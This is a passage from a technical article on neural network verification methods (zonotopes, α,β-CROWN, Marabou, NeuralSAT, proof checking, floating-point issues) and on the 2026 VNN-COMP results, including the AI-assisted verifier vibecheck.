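In the small network, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε2, so z1 = 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2. With a = b = 0.5, the two neurons become

- h1 = 0.25 + 0.25ε1 − 0.25ε2 + 0.25ε3
- h2 = 0.25 − 0.25ε1 + 0.25ε2 + 0.25ε4

The input symbols cancel in the sum, which leaves y = 0.5 + 0.25ε3 + 0.25ε4. So y lies between 0 and 1, which proves property A.

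The same mechanism helps when a property compares two outputs, as local robustness does. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which one output is 3ε0 + 2ε1 − 2 and another is ε0 + 2ε1. Their ranges, −7 to 3 and −3 to 3, overlap, but the first minus the second is 2ε0 − 2, which is never positive. PyRAT therefore adds a layer to the end of the network to calculate such differences.

The band is wider than the star's triangle. In the formula above, h1 can be as low as −0.5, although no ReLU returns a negative number. PyRAT deals with this partly by calculating interval bounds as well and keeping the overlap. It can also add the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z to the zonotope, which reduces the band to exactly the triangle.

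With constraints, the limits are no longer a simple sum. If each constraint k has the form Σ A_kj·ε_j + b_k ≥ 0, PyRAT gives it a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 and uses the lower bound

β − Σ_j |a_j − Σ_k λ_k·A_kj| − Σ_k λ_k·b_k.

Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so PyRAT can search for good multipliers by gradient ascent and stop at any time. For h1 and the single constraint h1 ≥ 0, λ = 0 gives the old limit of −0.5, and λ = 1 gives the exact limit of 0.

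When one pass does not settle the question, PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

CORA splits both at once. Between passes, it also shrinks the input set to the part that could still contain a counterexample. It can do this because the inputs and outputs share noise symbols. Suppose an output is unsafe if h1 exceeds 0.9. The formula for h1 shows that this requires ε1 − ε2 + ε3 > 2.6. No symbol exceeds 1 in size, so ε1 must be above 0.6 and ε2 below −0.6, which puts x1 above 0.8 and x2 below 0.2. On this smaller square the first ReLU is stable and h1 is exactly x1 − x2, so a second pass narrows the square to x1 above 0.9 and x2 below 0.1. If the remaining set becomes empty, no counterexample exists.

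CORA's developers tested this refinement in *Out of the Shadows* (2025). Each pass took longer, but the longest verification time fell by 53.5% on the ACAS Xu problems and by 37.7% on safeNLP, a set of sentence classification problems. CORA also runs much faster because it processes many subproblems together on a graphics processor.

### Optimised linear bounds in α,β-CROWN

The lower line of an unstable ReLU can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best choice depends on the other neurons. In the small network, slopes α1 and α2 give

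y ≥ α1(x1 − x2) + α2(x2 − x1) = (α1 − α2)(x1 − x2).

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is −|α1 − α2|, so slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower bound of −1, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum.

Standard CROWN fixes the slopes by a rule of thumb. α-CROWN searches for the slopes that make the bound as tight as possible, by solving

max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)),

where L is the lower bound that backward substitution produces. It calculates the bound, adjusts every slope in the direction that improves it, moves any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back into it, and repeats. Any slopes within the range give a valid bound, so an imperfect search costs precision but not soundness. Upper bounds benefit too in deeper networks, because neurons with negative weights use their lower lines there.

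The β handles splits. After a split, the verifier needs a bound only for inputs that satisfy the new condition, say z ≥ 0, but backward substitution takes its maximum over the whole input box. β-CROWN includes the condition by adding a multiple of it to the expression:

max of f(x) where z ≥ 0 ≤ min over β ≥ 0 of (max over the whole box of f(x) + β·z).

This is valid because β·z is never negative where the condition holds. PyRAT's multipliers for constrained zonotopes rest on the same principle.

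For property C, in the half where x1 is at least x2, the upper line for the second neuron is h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, which reaches 1 somewhere in the square. Adding β(x1 − x2) with β = 0.5 cancels the input terms and lowers the bound to 0.5. That is still above 0.4, so the verifier splits on the second ReLU as well. If z2 is at most 0, then h2 is zero. If z2 is at least 0, then h2 = x2 − x1, and β = 1 lowers its bound to 0. These two cases prove the property for this half, and the other half works the same way with h1.

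Neither calculation needs a linear programming solver. Both consist of the matrix operations that graphics processors were built for, so α,β-CROWN can bound many subproblems at the same time. Its developers have added other techniques. Cutting planes are extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neurons, and a more general form of branch and bound splits functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks the tool can also hand the question to a mixed-integer solver, which describes each unstable ReLU exactly with a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

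h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·δ, h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, these inequalities force h = z, and if δ is 0, they force h = 0. Tighter bounds l and u still help, because they leave the solver fewer possibilities to check.

### Solver-style search in Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou and its predecessor, Reluplex, build on methods from logic solvers. Reluplex extended the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation, and corrects them one pair at a time.

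For property B, Reluplex would look for an input that gives y > 0.8. It might start with x1 = x2 = 0 and h1 = 0.9, which satisfies y > 0.8 but violates h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Raising x1 to 0.9 corrects the first ReLU. The second is also correct, since x2 − x1 is negative and h2 is 0, so the input (0.9, 0) is a real counterexample. If the same ReLU repeatedly needs correcting, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, according to the sign of that ReLU's input.

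*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version of Marabou, which has adopted techniques from the other tools. For one benchmark in the 2024 competition, Marabou first calculated DeepPoly bounds, as CROWN does, and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

NeuralSAT uses another idea from logic solvers, recording why a branch failed. In its framework, DPLL(T), a Boolean solver decides which ReLUs are active, meaning that their input is positive, and a second component checks whether any allowed input is consistent with those decisions. This check uses linear bounds of the α-CROWN kind, and LeCates and Wu note that NeuralSAT relies on the same software library as α,β-CROWN. When the check fails, the solver records the reason as a clause, a rule that all later decisions must satisfy.

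A search for a counterexample to property C needs both neurons to exceed 0.4, and could go as follows:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, h1 is 0. The solver records "the first is active".
- If the second ReLU is inactive, h2 is 0. The solver records "the second is active".
- If both are active, x1 would have to be both larger and smaller than x2. The solver records "at least one is inactive".

No combination satisfies all three clauses, so there is no counterexample. This saves no work on two neurons, but if the same pair were in a network with 300 ReLUs, the last clause would rule out every combination in which both are active, regardless of the other 298. Plain branch and bound may have to find that conflict again in many separate branches.

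### What makes a question hard

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, TLLVerifyBench, has networks with up to 67 million parameters but just two inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can cut the input set into small boxes until the bounds are tight enough. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but 2^784 for a small image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels, so for images the tools usually split on ReLUs instead.

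With that approach, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of subproblems in the worst case. The number of unstable ReLUs grows with the size of the input set, and it can be zero. Suppose that, in the small network, x1 is within 0.1 of 0.9 and x2 is within 0.1 of 0.1. Then x1 − x2 lies between 0.6 and 1, both ReLUs are stable, and interval bounds alone show that y stays above 0.5, the threshold between "close" and "far apart". Over the full square, both ReLUs are unstable.

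Demarchi and colleagues saw this growth when they tested pyNeVer's complete analysis with a limit of 15 minutes per question. It settled all 100 questions about a network with 128 neurons that balances a pole on a cart, but only 6 of 96 about a network with 768 neurons that steers an aircraft into formation. They attribute this to the number of stars, which grows very rapidly once the first layers have 256 neurons each. α,β-CROWN settled all 96, so the difficulty lay partly in pyNeVer's method.

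Some functions other than ReLU can be rewritten using ReLUs. For example, Lemesle and colleagues replace the maximum of two numbers by max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The sigmoid can't be rewritten this way because it has no straight pieces. PyRAT encloses it in a band between two parallel lines, as it does with an unstable ReLU. Since a sigmoid is never stable, PyRAT needs such a band on every interval. The band is about 0.004 high for inputs between 0 and 0.8, but about 0.28 high for inputs between −4 and 4, which is more than a quarter of the function's whole range. Splitting the interval makes the band thinner but never removes it, whereas a single split makes a ReLU exact.

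Transformers, the networks behind language models, combine these difficulties. They have many inputs, use the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions, and multiply varying quantities together. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies CORA to language models, notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle networks of that size.

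## What does a "verified" answer guarantee?

An incomplete verifier leaves more properties undecided, but its proofs are no weaker, because they depend only on soundness. Other compromises do weaken the guarantee. In the 2026 competition, "unsat" could mean an exact proof, a statement about probability or a well-informed guess, depending on the tool. Even an exact proof covers only the property in the file, and it usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. Verifiers are also complicated programs that have bugs.

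### Proofs, probabilities and guesses

α,β-CROWN, Marabou and pyNeVer's complete analysis use methods that are sound and complete for ReLU networks, so a missing answer means only that time or memory ran out.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool from RWTH Aachen University, is sound but incomplete. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. More time would not help, because SuperSimple never splits a problem into smaller ones. An "unknown" is not evidence that the network violates the property. For example, Property C, that the two neurons of the small network never both exceed 0.4, is true, but these bounds can't prove it.

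NNV and n2v also offer conformal prediction, a statistical method that works better on large networks but, according to NNV's developers, provides only probabilistic guarantees. In its simplest form, the method draws 100 random inputs from the same source and compares their outputs. Each input is equally likely to give the largest output, so the chance that the last output exceeds the other 99 is at most 1%. For the small network, the largest of 99 outputs would typically be a little above 0.9. The network would therefore appear to satisfy a rule that y must stay below 0.99, although it breaks that rule at (1, 0).

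Such a result helps estimate how often a network will fail in ordinary use, but it does not rule out a failure. It also depends on future inputs coming from the same source as the samples, which is unlikely to hold if an attacker chooses them. The competition's tables put all "unsat" answers in one column, so readers cannot tell from them which of NNV's and n2v's answers were probabilistic.

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, gives no guarantee for "unsat". It runs the network on evenly spread sample points, then uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further up or down. It answers "unsat" if the resulting range of outputs does not overlap the unsafe set. Unlike a sound verifier's range, this one may be too small, so it can miss a violation. Das calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

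SobolBox nevertheless received credit for 204 "unsat" answers in the main part of the competition, and the organisers marked only two of its results as incorrect. Its record looks good partly because an "unsat" answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox got credit for nine "unsat" answers, one more than any other tool.

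### A proof of the wrong property

No verifier can determine whether a property expresses what its author wanted. A typo in the file can make a false property look proved. If someone typed 10.0 instead of 0.0 as the lower limit for x1 in the file for property B, x1 would have to be at least 10 and at most 1. No input meets both limits, so every verifier would correctly return "unsat", although the intended property fails at (1, 0).

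A carefully written property can also fail to cover some of the inputs it was meant to cover. The safeNLP benchmark concerns text classifiers, such as one that should recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Each property is based on variants of a sentence that were generated to keep its meaning. A language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the property requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains these lists. A proof covers infinitely many points, but a rewording that wasn't among the generated variants may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

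Other benchmarks replace part of the real problem with something that verifiers can handle:

- To check that a controller keeps a drone stable, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them.
- To check robustness against slanted handwriting, the Marabou team used a second network that generates slanted digits. A proof covers only the digits that this network can draw.
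- A database index used several networks, with one network choosing which other network to run. Verifiers could not easily handle the choice, so the benchmark's authors trained one larger network to do the whole job.

These are reasonable ways to build a benchmark, and the proposals disclose the substitutions. In a real application, someone would have to show separately that the substitute is close enough to the original.

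### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The calculations in the previous section treat weights and inputs as real numbers. Computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating point, which rounds the result of every operation to about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first sum is rounded to 100,000,000, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. An ONNX file does not necessarily fix the order, so the same file can produce different outputs on different machines.

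Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example in which rounding makes a true property false. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart above 16 as just below it, so when the computer adds 1 to the larger input, it rounds 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator too large and the result too small.

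Errors of this size matter only when an output is very close to the limit. If a verifier shows that an output stays below 0.9 and the property allows anything up to 1, an error in the seventh digit is harmless. But Manino and colleagues cite earlier studies in which numerical differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs.

Their own data suggest that such cases were rare in two older competition benchmarks. They translated the networks into C code and ran the known counterexamples on it. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 properties that competition tools had found to be false, and none worked for the other two. No similar test exists for a proof, because running the network on a few inputs cannot confirm a claim about all of them.

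Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. An upper bound that should be 1.00000001 may be computed as 1, and the verifier would then wrongly report a limit of 1 as proven. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for this rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't say the same about graphics processors, which PyRAT also uses for large networks.

### Verifying the code that runs

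One way to close the gap is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C code, including its floating-point arithmetic. To test how well they handle neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs. Each program accepts any input in a given range, runs neural network code, and calls an error function if the output breaks the property being checked. The verifier has to determine whether the program can reach that call.

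The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462, and the researchers established the right answers in advance. For functions of one variable, they tried every 32-bit number. Other programs were built so that the answer was known. But for 125 of the programs whose property supposedly holds, the researchers had to trust proofs from neural network verifiers, which ignore rounding.

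They ran eight software verifiers on the programs, with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each case:

| Software verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

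On average, the tools answered 11% of the cases correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most errors were false alarms, in which the tool reported a nonexistent fault. PeSCo's ten errors were more serious because it declared unsafe programs safe. ESBMC had the best record among the tools that made no errors. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unchanged, with the settings from a public competition for software verifiers.

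Network size was the main obstacle. The tools did best on single layers, where they solved 42% of the cases on average. On the 331 cases from the neural network competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other tools gave no answers. These networks have between 64 and 512 neurons, while neural network verifiers can prove some properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For now, a user who wants a proof about a network of realistic size has to accept the idealised arithmetic.

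Standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential, were another obstacle because their exact results depend on the software library. Adding the source code of one such library to the 180 programs that needed it eliminated nearly all the incorrect answers from CBMC and Pinaka.

The first NeuroCodeBench had already exposed a serious bug in ESBMC, a faulty implementation of one of its proof methods. When the researchers ran old versions of ESBMC on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, they found a sharp rise in "safe" answers around 2022 and 2023, many of them wrong, and traced it to this bug. The number of incorrect answers fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version. The 2025 version solved 231 cases but made ten errors, and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

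### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding complicates even the simple check of running the network on a "sat" answer's counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance, so a true property could be judged false. Property A, for example, requires y to be at most 1 on the square. The input (1.00005, 0) lies just outside the square and gives y = 1.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would have accepted it as a counterexample, even though a tool that proved property A would have been right.

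Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The organisers ignore the output that the tool reports and run the network themselves, with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. There are three possible results:

- If the input and the recalculated output both satisfy the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "unsat" is wrong.
- If the input satisfies its constraints exactly but the output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full points. Its counterexample cannot be used to penalise tools that answered "unsat".
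- Otherwise the counterexample is incorrect.

The input (1.00005, 0) now fails. The input (1, 0) lies inside the square and gives y = 1, just short of the y > 1 that a counterexample requires. A tool that returned it would still get full points, and so would a tool that proved property A. The organisers accepted such contradictions to avoid penalising tools for tiny differences in arithmetic. Their reference run also rounds its results, so another version of ONNX Runtime might lead to a different decision on a borderline counterexample. Fixing the version makes the decision repeatable but does not show which answer is right in real arithmetic.

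### How do developers test a verifier?

If no tool can find a counterexample, a false "unsat" answer goes unnoticed. Some benchmarks make this more likely. The α,β-CROWN team built one from vision transformers and removed most images for which a standard attack could find a counterexample, to leave only difficult questions. In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, answered "unsat" to all 200 questions. α,β-CROWN came next with 123. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the α,β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound results.

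SAT ReLU avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. Edoardo Manino, who proposed it, generated 50 logical formulas that are true for some assignment of their variables and 50 that are true for none. He then turned each formula into a network, using an encoding adapted from Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete. Each clause has a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these ReLU outputs, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

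The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, however, so fractions can make every neuron output 0 even when the clauses can't all be satisfied. For example, no choice of true and false satisfies all four of the clauses "x1 or x2", "x1 or not x2", "not x1 or x2" and "not x1 or not x2", but at x1 = x2 = 0.5 all four neurons output 0. To exclude fractions, a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs and is required to be at most 0. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Manino and colleagues point out that the original proof used a different condition, which failed to exclude anything, and the new condition repairs the argument.

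SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 questions about larger networks with about 12,000 inputs. The strongest tools now find most of its planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and vibecheck 39, while PyRAT found seven and CORA none. A tool that misses a counterexample makes an error only if it answers "unsat". CORA, for example, proved 14 properties without error.

Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate results. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the bounds ACT has calculated. If a verifier concluded that h1 in the small network never exceeds 0.9, running the input (1, 0) would expose the error, even if the final answer were right.

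After a test reveals an error in a verifier, someone still has to find the cause, which is difficult when the network has hundreds of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) automates part of this work. It starts from a question on which two verifiers disagree, and runs the network on the counterexample that one of them reports to see which is wrong. It then simplifies the network step by step, keeping a change only if the faulty verifier still makes a mistake. It can replace a layer of ReLUs with the linear functions they follow on the counterexample, which lets it merge neighbouring layers. It can also merge pairs of neurons.

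Elsaleh and Katz tried DelBugV on 13 cases from the 2021 competition. It removed between 95% and 99% of the neurons, and one network shrank from 1,306 neurons to 11. In six cases, only an input and an output layer remained, with no ReLUs, so the verifier was wrong about a purely linear function. They measured how far the networks shrank, but not whether this helped developers fix the bugs. There is also a small risk that simplifying a network triggers a new error in the verifier that was originally correct. Comparing the faulty verifier with several others reduces this risk.

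### Incorrect results in 2026

The 2026 competition asked 3,373 questions in its main part. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) and 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malware classification (2), ACAS Xu (1), control certificates (1) |
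| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The heading covers two faults. The more serious is returning "unsat" when a counterexample exists, which means a faulty network is reported as safe. The other is returning "sat" without a valid counterexample, in which case the answer may still be correct but the tool has failed to provide the evidence. The published totals combine the two, so they are not a count of false proofs.

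Agate shows how misleading the total can be. Its author, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The results largely support this. Agate got no credit for counterexamples on any benchmark, and on safeNLP, where 662 properties fail, the organisers marked 661 of its answers as incorrect. But the bug may not explain Agate's one incorrect result on the benchmark of networks for computer systems. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties there, so "unsat" would have been right, and Agate must have reported a violation that did not exist.

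The remaining five tools, vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v, had no incorrect results. Vibecheck's record is notable because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. But a clean record means only that nobody found an error in the tool's answers to these questions. Errors also carry a heavy penalty, which encourages developers to leave doubtful cases unanswered.

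### Proofs that another program can check

Testing can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot show that none remain. Proving an entire verifier as large as Marabou correct would be close to impossible. Some researchers have therefore borrowed an approach from logic solvers, in which the verifier produces a proof of each "unsat" answer and a much simpler program checks the proof.

Marabou's proofs rest on the Farkas lemma, a classic result about linear constraints. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, the lemma guarantees that one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. For property A, the verifier has to show that y > 1 is impossible. In simplified form, it could split the problem on the sign of x1 − x2. In the half where x1 is at least x2, h2 is 0, and the constraints include

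- y − h1 − h2 = 0
- h1 − x1 + x2 = 0

Multiplying both equations by 1 and adding them gives y − h2 − x1 + x2 = 0. But y is more than 1, h2 is 0, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0, so the left-hand side must be more than 0, which is a contradiction. A checker can confirm this from the multipliers (1, 1) alone. The other half works the same way.

A full proof is a tree that records every split, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the splits leave no gaps and that the multipliers produce a contradiction in every branch. It doesn't need Marabou's methods for choosing splits or finding the multipliers, where much of the complexity lies.

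The first checker for these proofs was an unverified C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect it. They proved that whenever it accepts a proof of "unsat", the constraints have no solution.

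This protects against bugs in Marabou's search and rounding errors in its calculations. It does not protect against a badly chosen property, or against rounding when the network itself runs. The theorem also takes the list of constraints as given, so it does not cover mistakes in translating the network file into that list.

The extra assurance takes time. On two benchmarks, Desmartin and colleagues found that their checker took on average between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking. Proofs can also take up a great deal of memory, because every split adds to the tree and, in the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. To produce a proof, the verifier has to switch off any shortcuts that its proof format cannot express, which slows the search.

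*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a way to make proofs smaller. CORA would merge neurons with similar bounds into a smaller network whose outputs enclose those of the original. Marabou would then prove the property for the smaller network, and a separate proof would show that the smaller network encloses the original. If the enclosure were too loose to prove the property, the method would restore some detail and try again. The paper describes work in progress and leaves evaluation for later, so it is not yet known how much smaller the proofs would be.

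Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is to require proofs of "unsat" answers. Under such a rule, SobolBox could no longer earn points for "unsat", because its search produces no proof.

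## How do the verifiers compare on shared benchmarks?

Developers often test their verifiers on problems they chose themselves. VNN-COMP, an annual contest, runs all entrants on the same problems under the same rules. α,β-CROWN won in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and a newcomer, vibecheck, came a close second in 2026. Below these two, a tool's rank depends heavily on how many kinds of network it can handle, so a low rank does not always mean a weak method.

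### How the contest works

Each question in the contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related questions. For the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues list 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in the regular track, which decides the main ranking, and six benchmarks with 245 questions in the extended track.

The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon computers, and each team chooses one of three machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor, 32 virtual processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The other three, nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple, ran on a machine with no graphics processor but twice as many cores and twice as much memory. Time limits depend on the benchmark. A tool has 20 seconds for each safeNLP question about a sentence classifier, but an average of 20 minutes for each question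 about VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a tool that gives up or runs out of time gets zero. An answer that is right with probability p therefore earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, so guessing helps only when p is above 93.75%. The scoring discourages wrong "unsat" answers less, because they lose points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

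The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the tool with the most points gets 100. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a benchmark of 50 questions:

| Tool (invented) | Correct | Incorrect | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Q | 45 | 1 | 300 | 75 |
| R | 20 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| S | 30 | 3 | −150 | 0 |

Q gave the most correct answers, but one error kept it out of first place. S has a negative total, which counts as 0. The final score is the sum of the scores on all benchmarks, so a perfect score in the 2026 regular track would be 2,400.

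Every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. One more correct answer therefore adds about 8 points to a leading tool's score on cersyve, which has 12 questions about safety certificates for control systems, but less than 0.1 on safeNLP, which has 1,080 questions.

Tools get no extra points for speed as long as they finish within the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu question, nnenum took 1 second, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN a little over 2, NeuralSAT 11 and NNV 98, and all five received 10 points. The difference would matter to someone repairing a network, who may have to run the verifier after every change.

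### The 2026 ranking

The table gives the full regular ranking, with extended-track scores in the last column. The fourth and fifth columns show how many regular benchmarks each tool has results for and its average score on them.

| Tool | Regular score | Questions solved | Benchmarks | Average score | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 24 | 97.7 | 600.0 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 24 | 94.9 | 574.0 |
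| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 24 | 75.6 | 478.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 22 | 78.4 | – |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 19 | 60.5 | 271.3 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 13 | 81.2 | 158.0 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 11 | 91.0 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 20 | 49.2 | 178.0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 16 | 41.6 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 11 | 59.1 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 12 | 40.8 | – |
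| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 11 | 41.0 | – |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 17 | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular questions and vibecheck 92%. They tied on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of the 65-point gap comes from one benchmark, on traffic sign classifiers whose weights or internal values can only be +1 or −1. There α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and vibecheck 22. Vibecheck gained ground on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers but also one wrong one. The error left it with 440 points to vibecheck's 530.

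Incorrect results also kept NeuralSAT out of third place. It scored 0 on safeNLP despite 963 correct answers, because the organisers marked 86 others as incorrect. If all its incorrect results had earned no points instead of a penalty, NeuralSAT would have had about 1,866 points and finished ahead of PyRAT.

The tool with the best result on a benchmark scores 100, even if it leaves some questions unsolved. On a set of networks trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN got 100 for solving 38 of 60 questions. One tool's result can also change the other tools' scores. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT's 200 "unsat" answers reduced α,β-CROWN's score for 123 proofs to 61.5. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have received 100 for the same answers.

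### How an AI coding tool produced the runner-up

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes the code.

Vibecheck combines other researchers' published methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, and the slope optimisation used in α-CROWN. Wehbe and Bak describe only one component, a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, as "maybe new".

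The two also entered nnenum, an older star-set verifier, with Eli Pregerson. Vibecheck solved more than twice as many questions, partly because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and has results for only half as many benchmarks. Even so, vibecheck shows that a small team with an AI coding tool can now match most of what a leading group built over years, at least in a field with published methods and public benchmarks for testing each new version.

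### The extended track and VNN-LIB 2.0

α,β-CROWN received credit for all 245 questions in the extended track. Four of the six benchmarks there, with 200 questions between them, exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the property format.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar and no standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own reader, and these readers accepted slightly different files, which can affect answers. Agate's reader, for example, could not handle strict inequalities such as y > 0.8 when its author submitted it. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar, strict rules for types, and readers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml.

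It can also express properties that the first version could not. The small network from the first section, whose output y is the distance between x1 and x2, can illustrate the main additions:

- Arithmetic on inputs and outputs. "y is at most x1 + x2" compares the output with a sum of inputs. It is true here, because neither input is negative.
- Several runs of one network. "If x1 is at least x2, raising x1 never lowers y" compares the outputs for two different inputs. Global robustness also needs two runs.
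- Several networks. The first section described a repair that lowers both output weights from 1 to 0.8. "The original and the repaired output never differ by more than 0.2" is a statement about two networks, and it is true because the difference is always 0.2·y.
- Nonlinear formulas, such as a limit on x1·x2.

Before VNN-LIB 2.0, benchmark designers had to build such conditions into the network. LinearizeNN tests whether a neural controller for a taxiing aircraft stays close to a simple linear formula of its inputs. Its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network, followed by a layer that evaluates the formula. In ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for an electrical grid, and the property limits how far those settings may violate the laws of power flow. These laws involve sines and cosines, so the designers built the power-flow calculation into the network.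 With both workarounds, the verifier has to analyze a larger network than the one meant for practical use.

Two of the new benchmarks are variants of ACAS Xu. The organisers had not yet received descriptions of them, but the name "monotonic" suggests a comparison of two runs and "isomorphic" a comparison of two networks. All 50 monotonic properties were false, and α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found all 50 counterexamples. On a third benchmark, for cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 50 properties, so at least one was credited as both proved and disproved. The tolerance for borderline counterexamples permits such contradictions.

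Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 was quick. Every regular benchmark came in both the old and new formats, and most tools could read most of the new files. If a tool could not read part of a new file, it could use the old version instead. The organisers want to use only the new format from next year.

### Where do the broader packages stand?

Three of the packages from the second section took part in 2026 and finished in the middle of the ranking. NNV came fifth, CORA (which also trains networks) sixth, and n2v eighth. No package that repairs networks entered.

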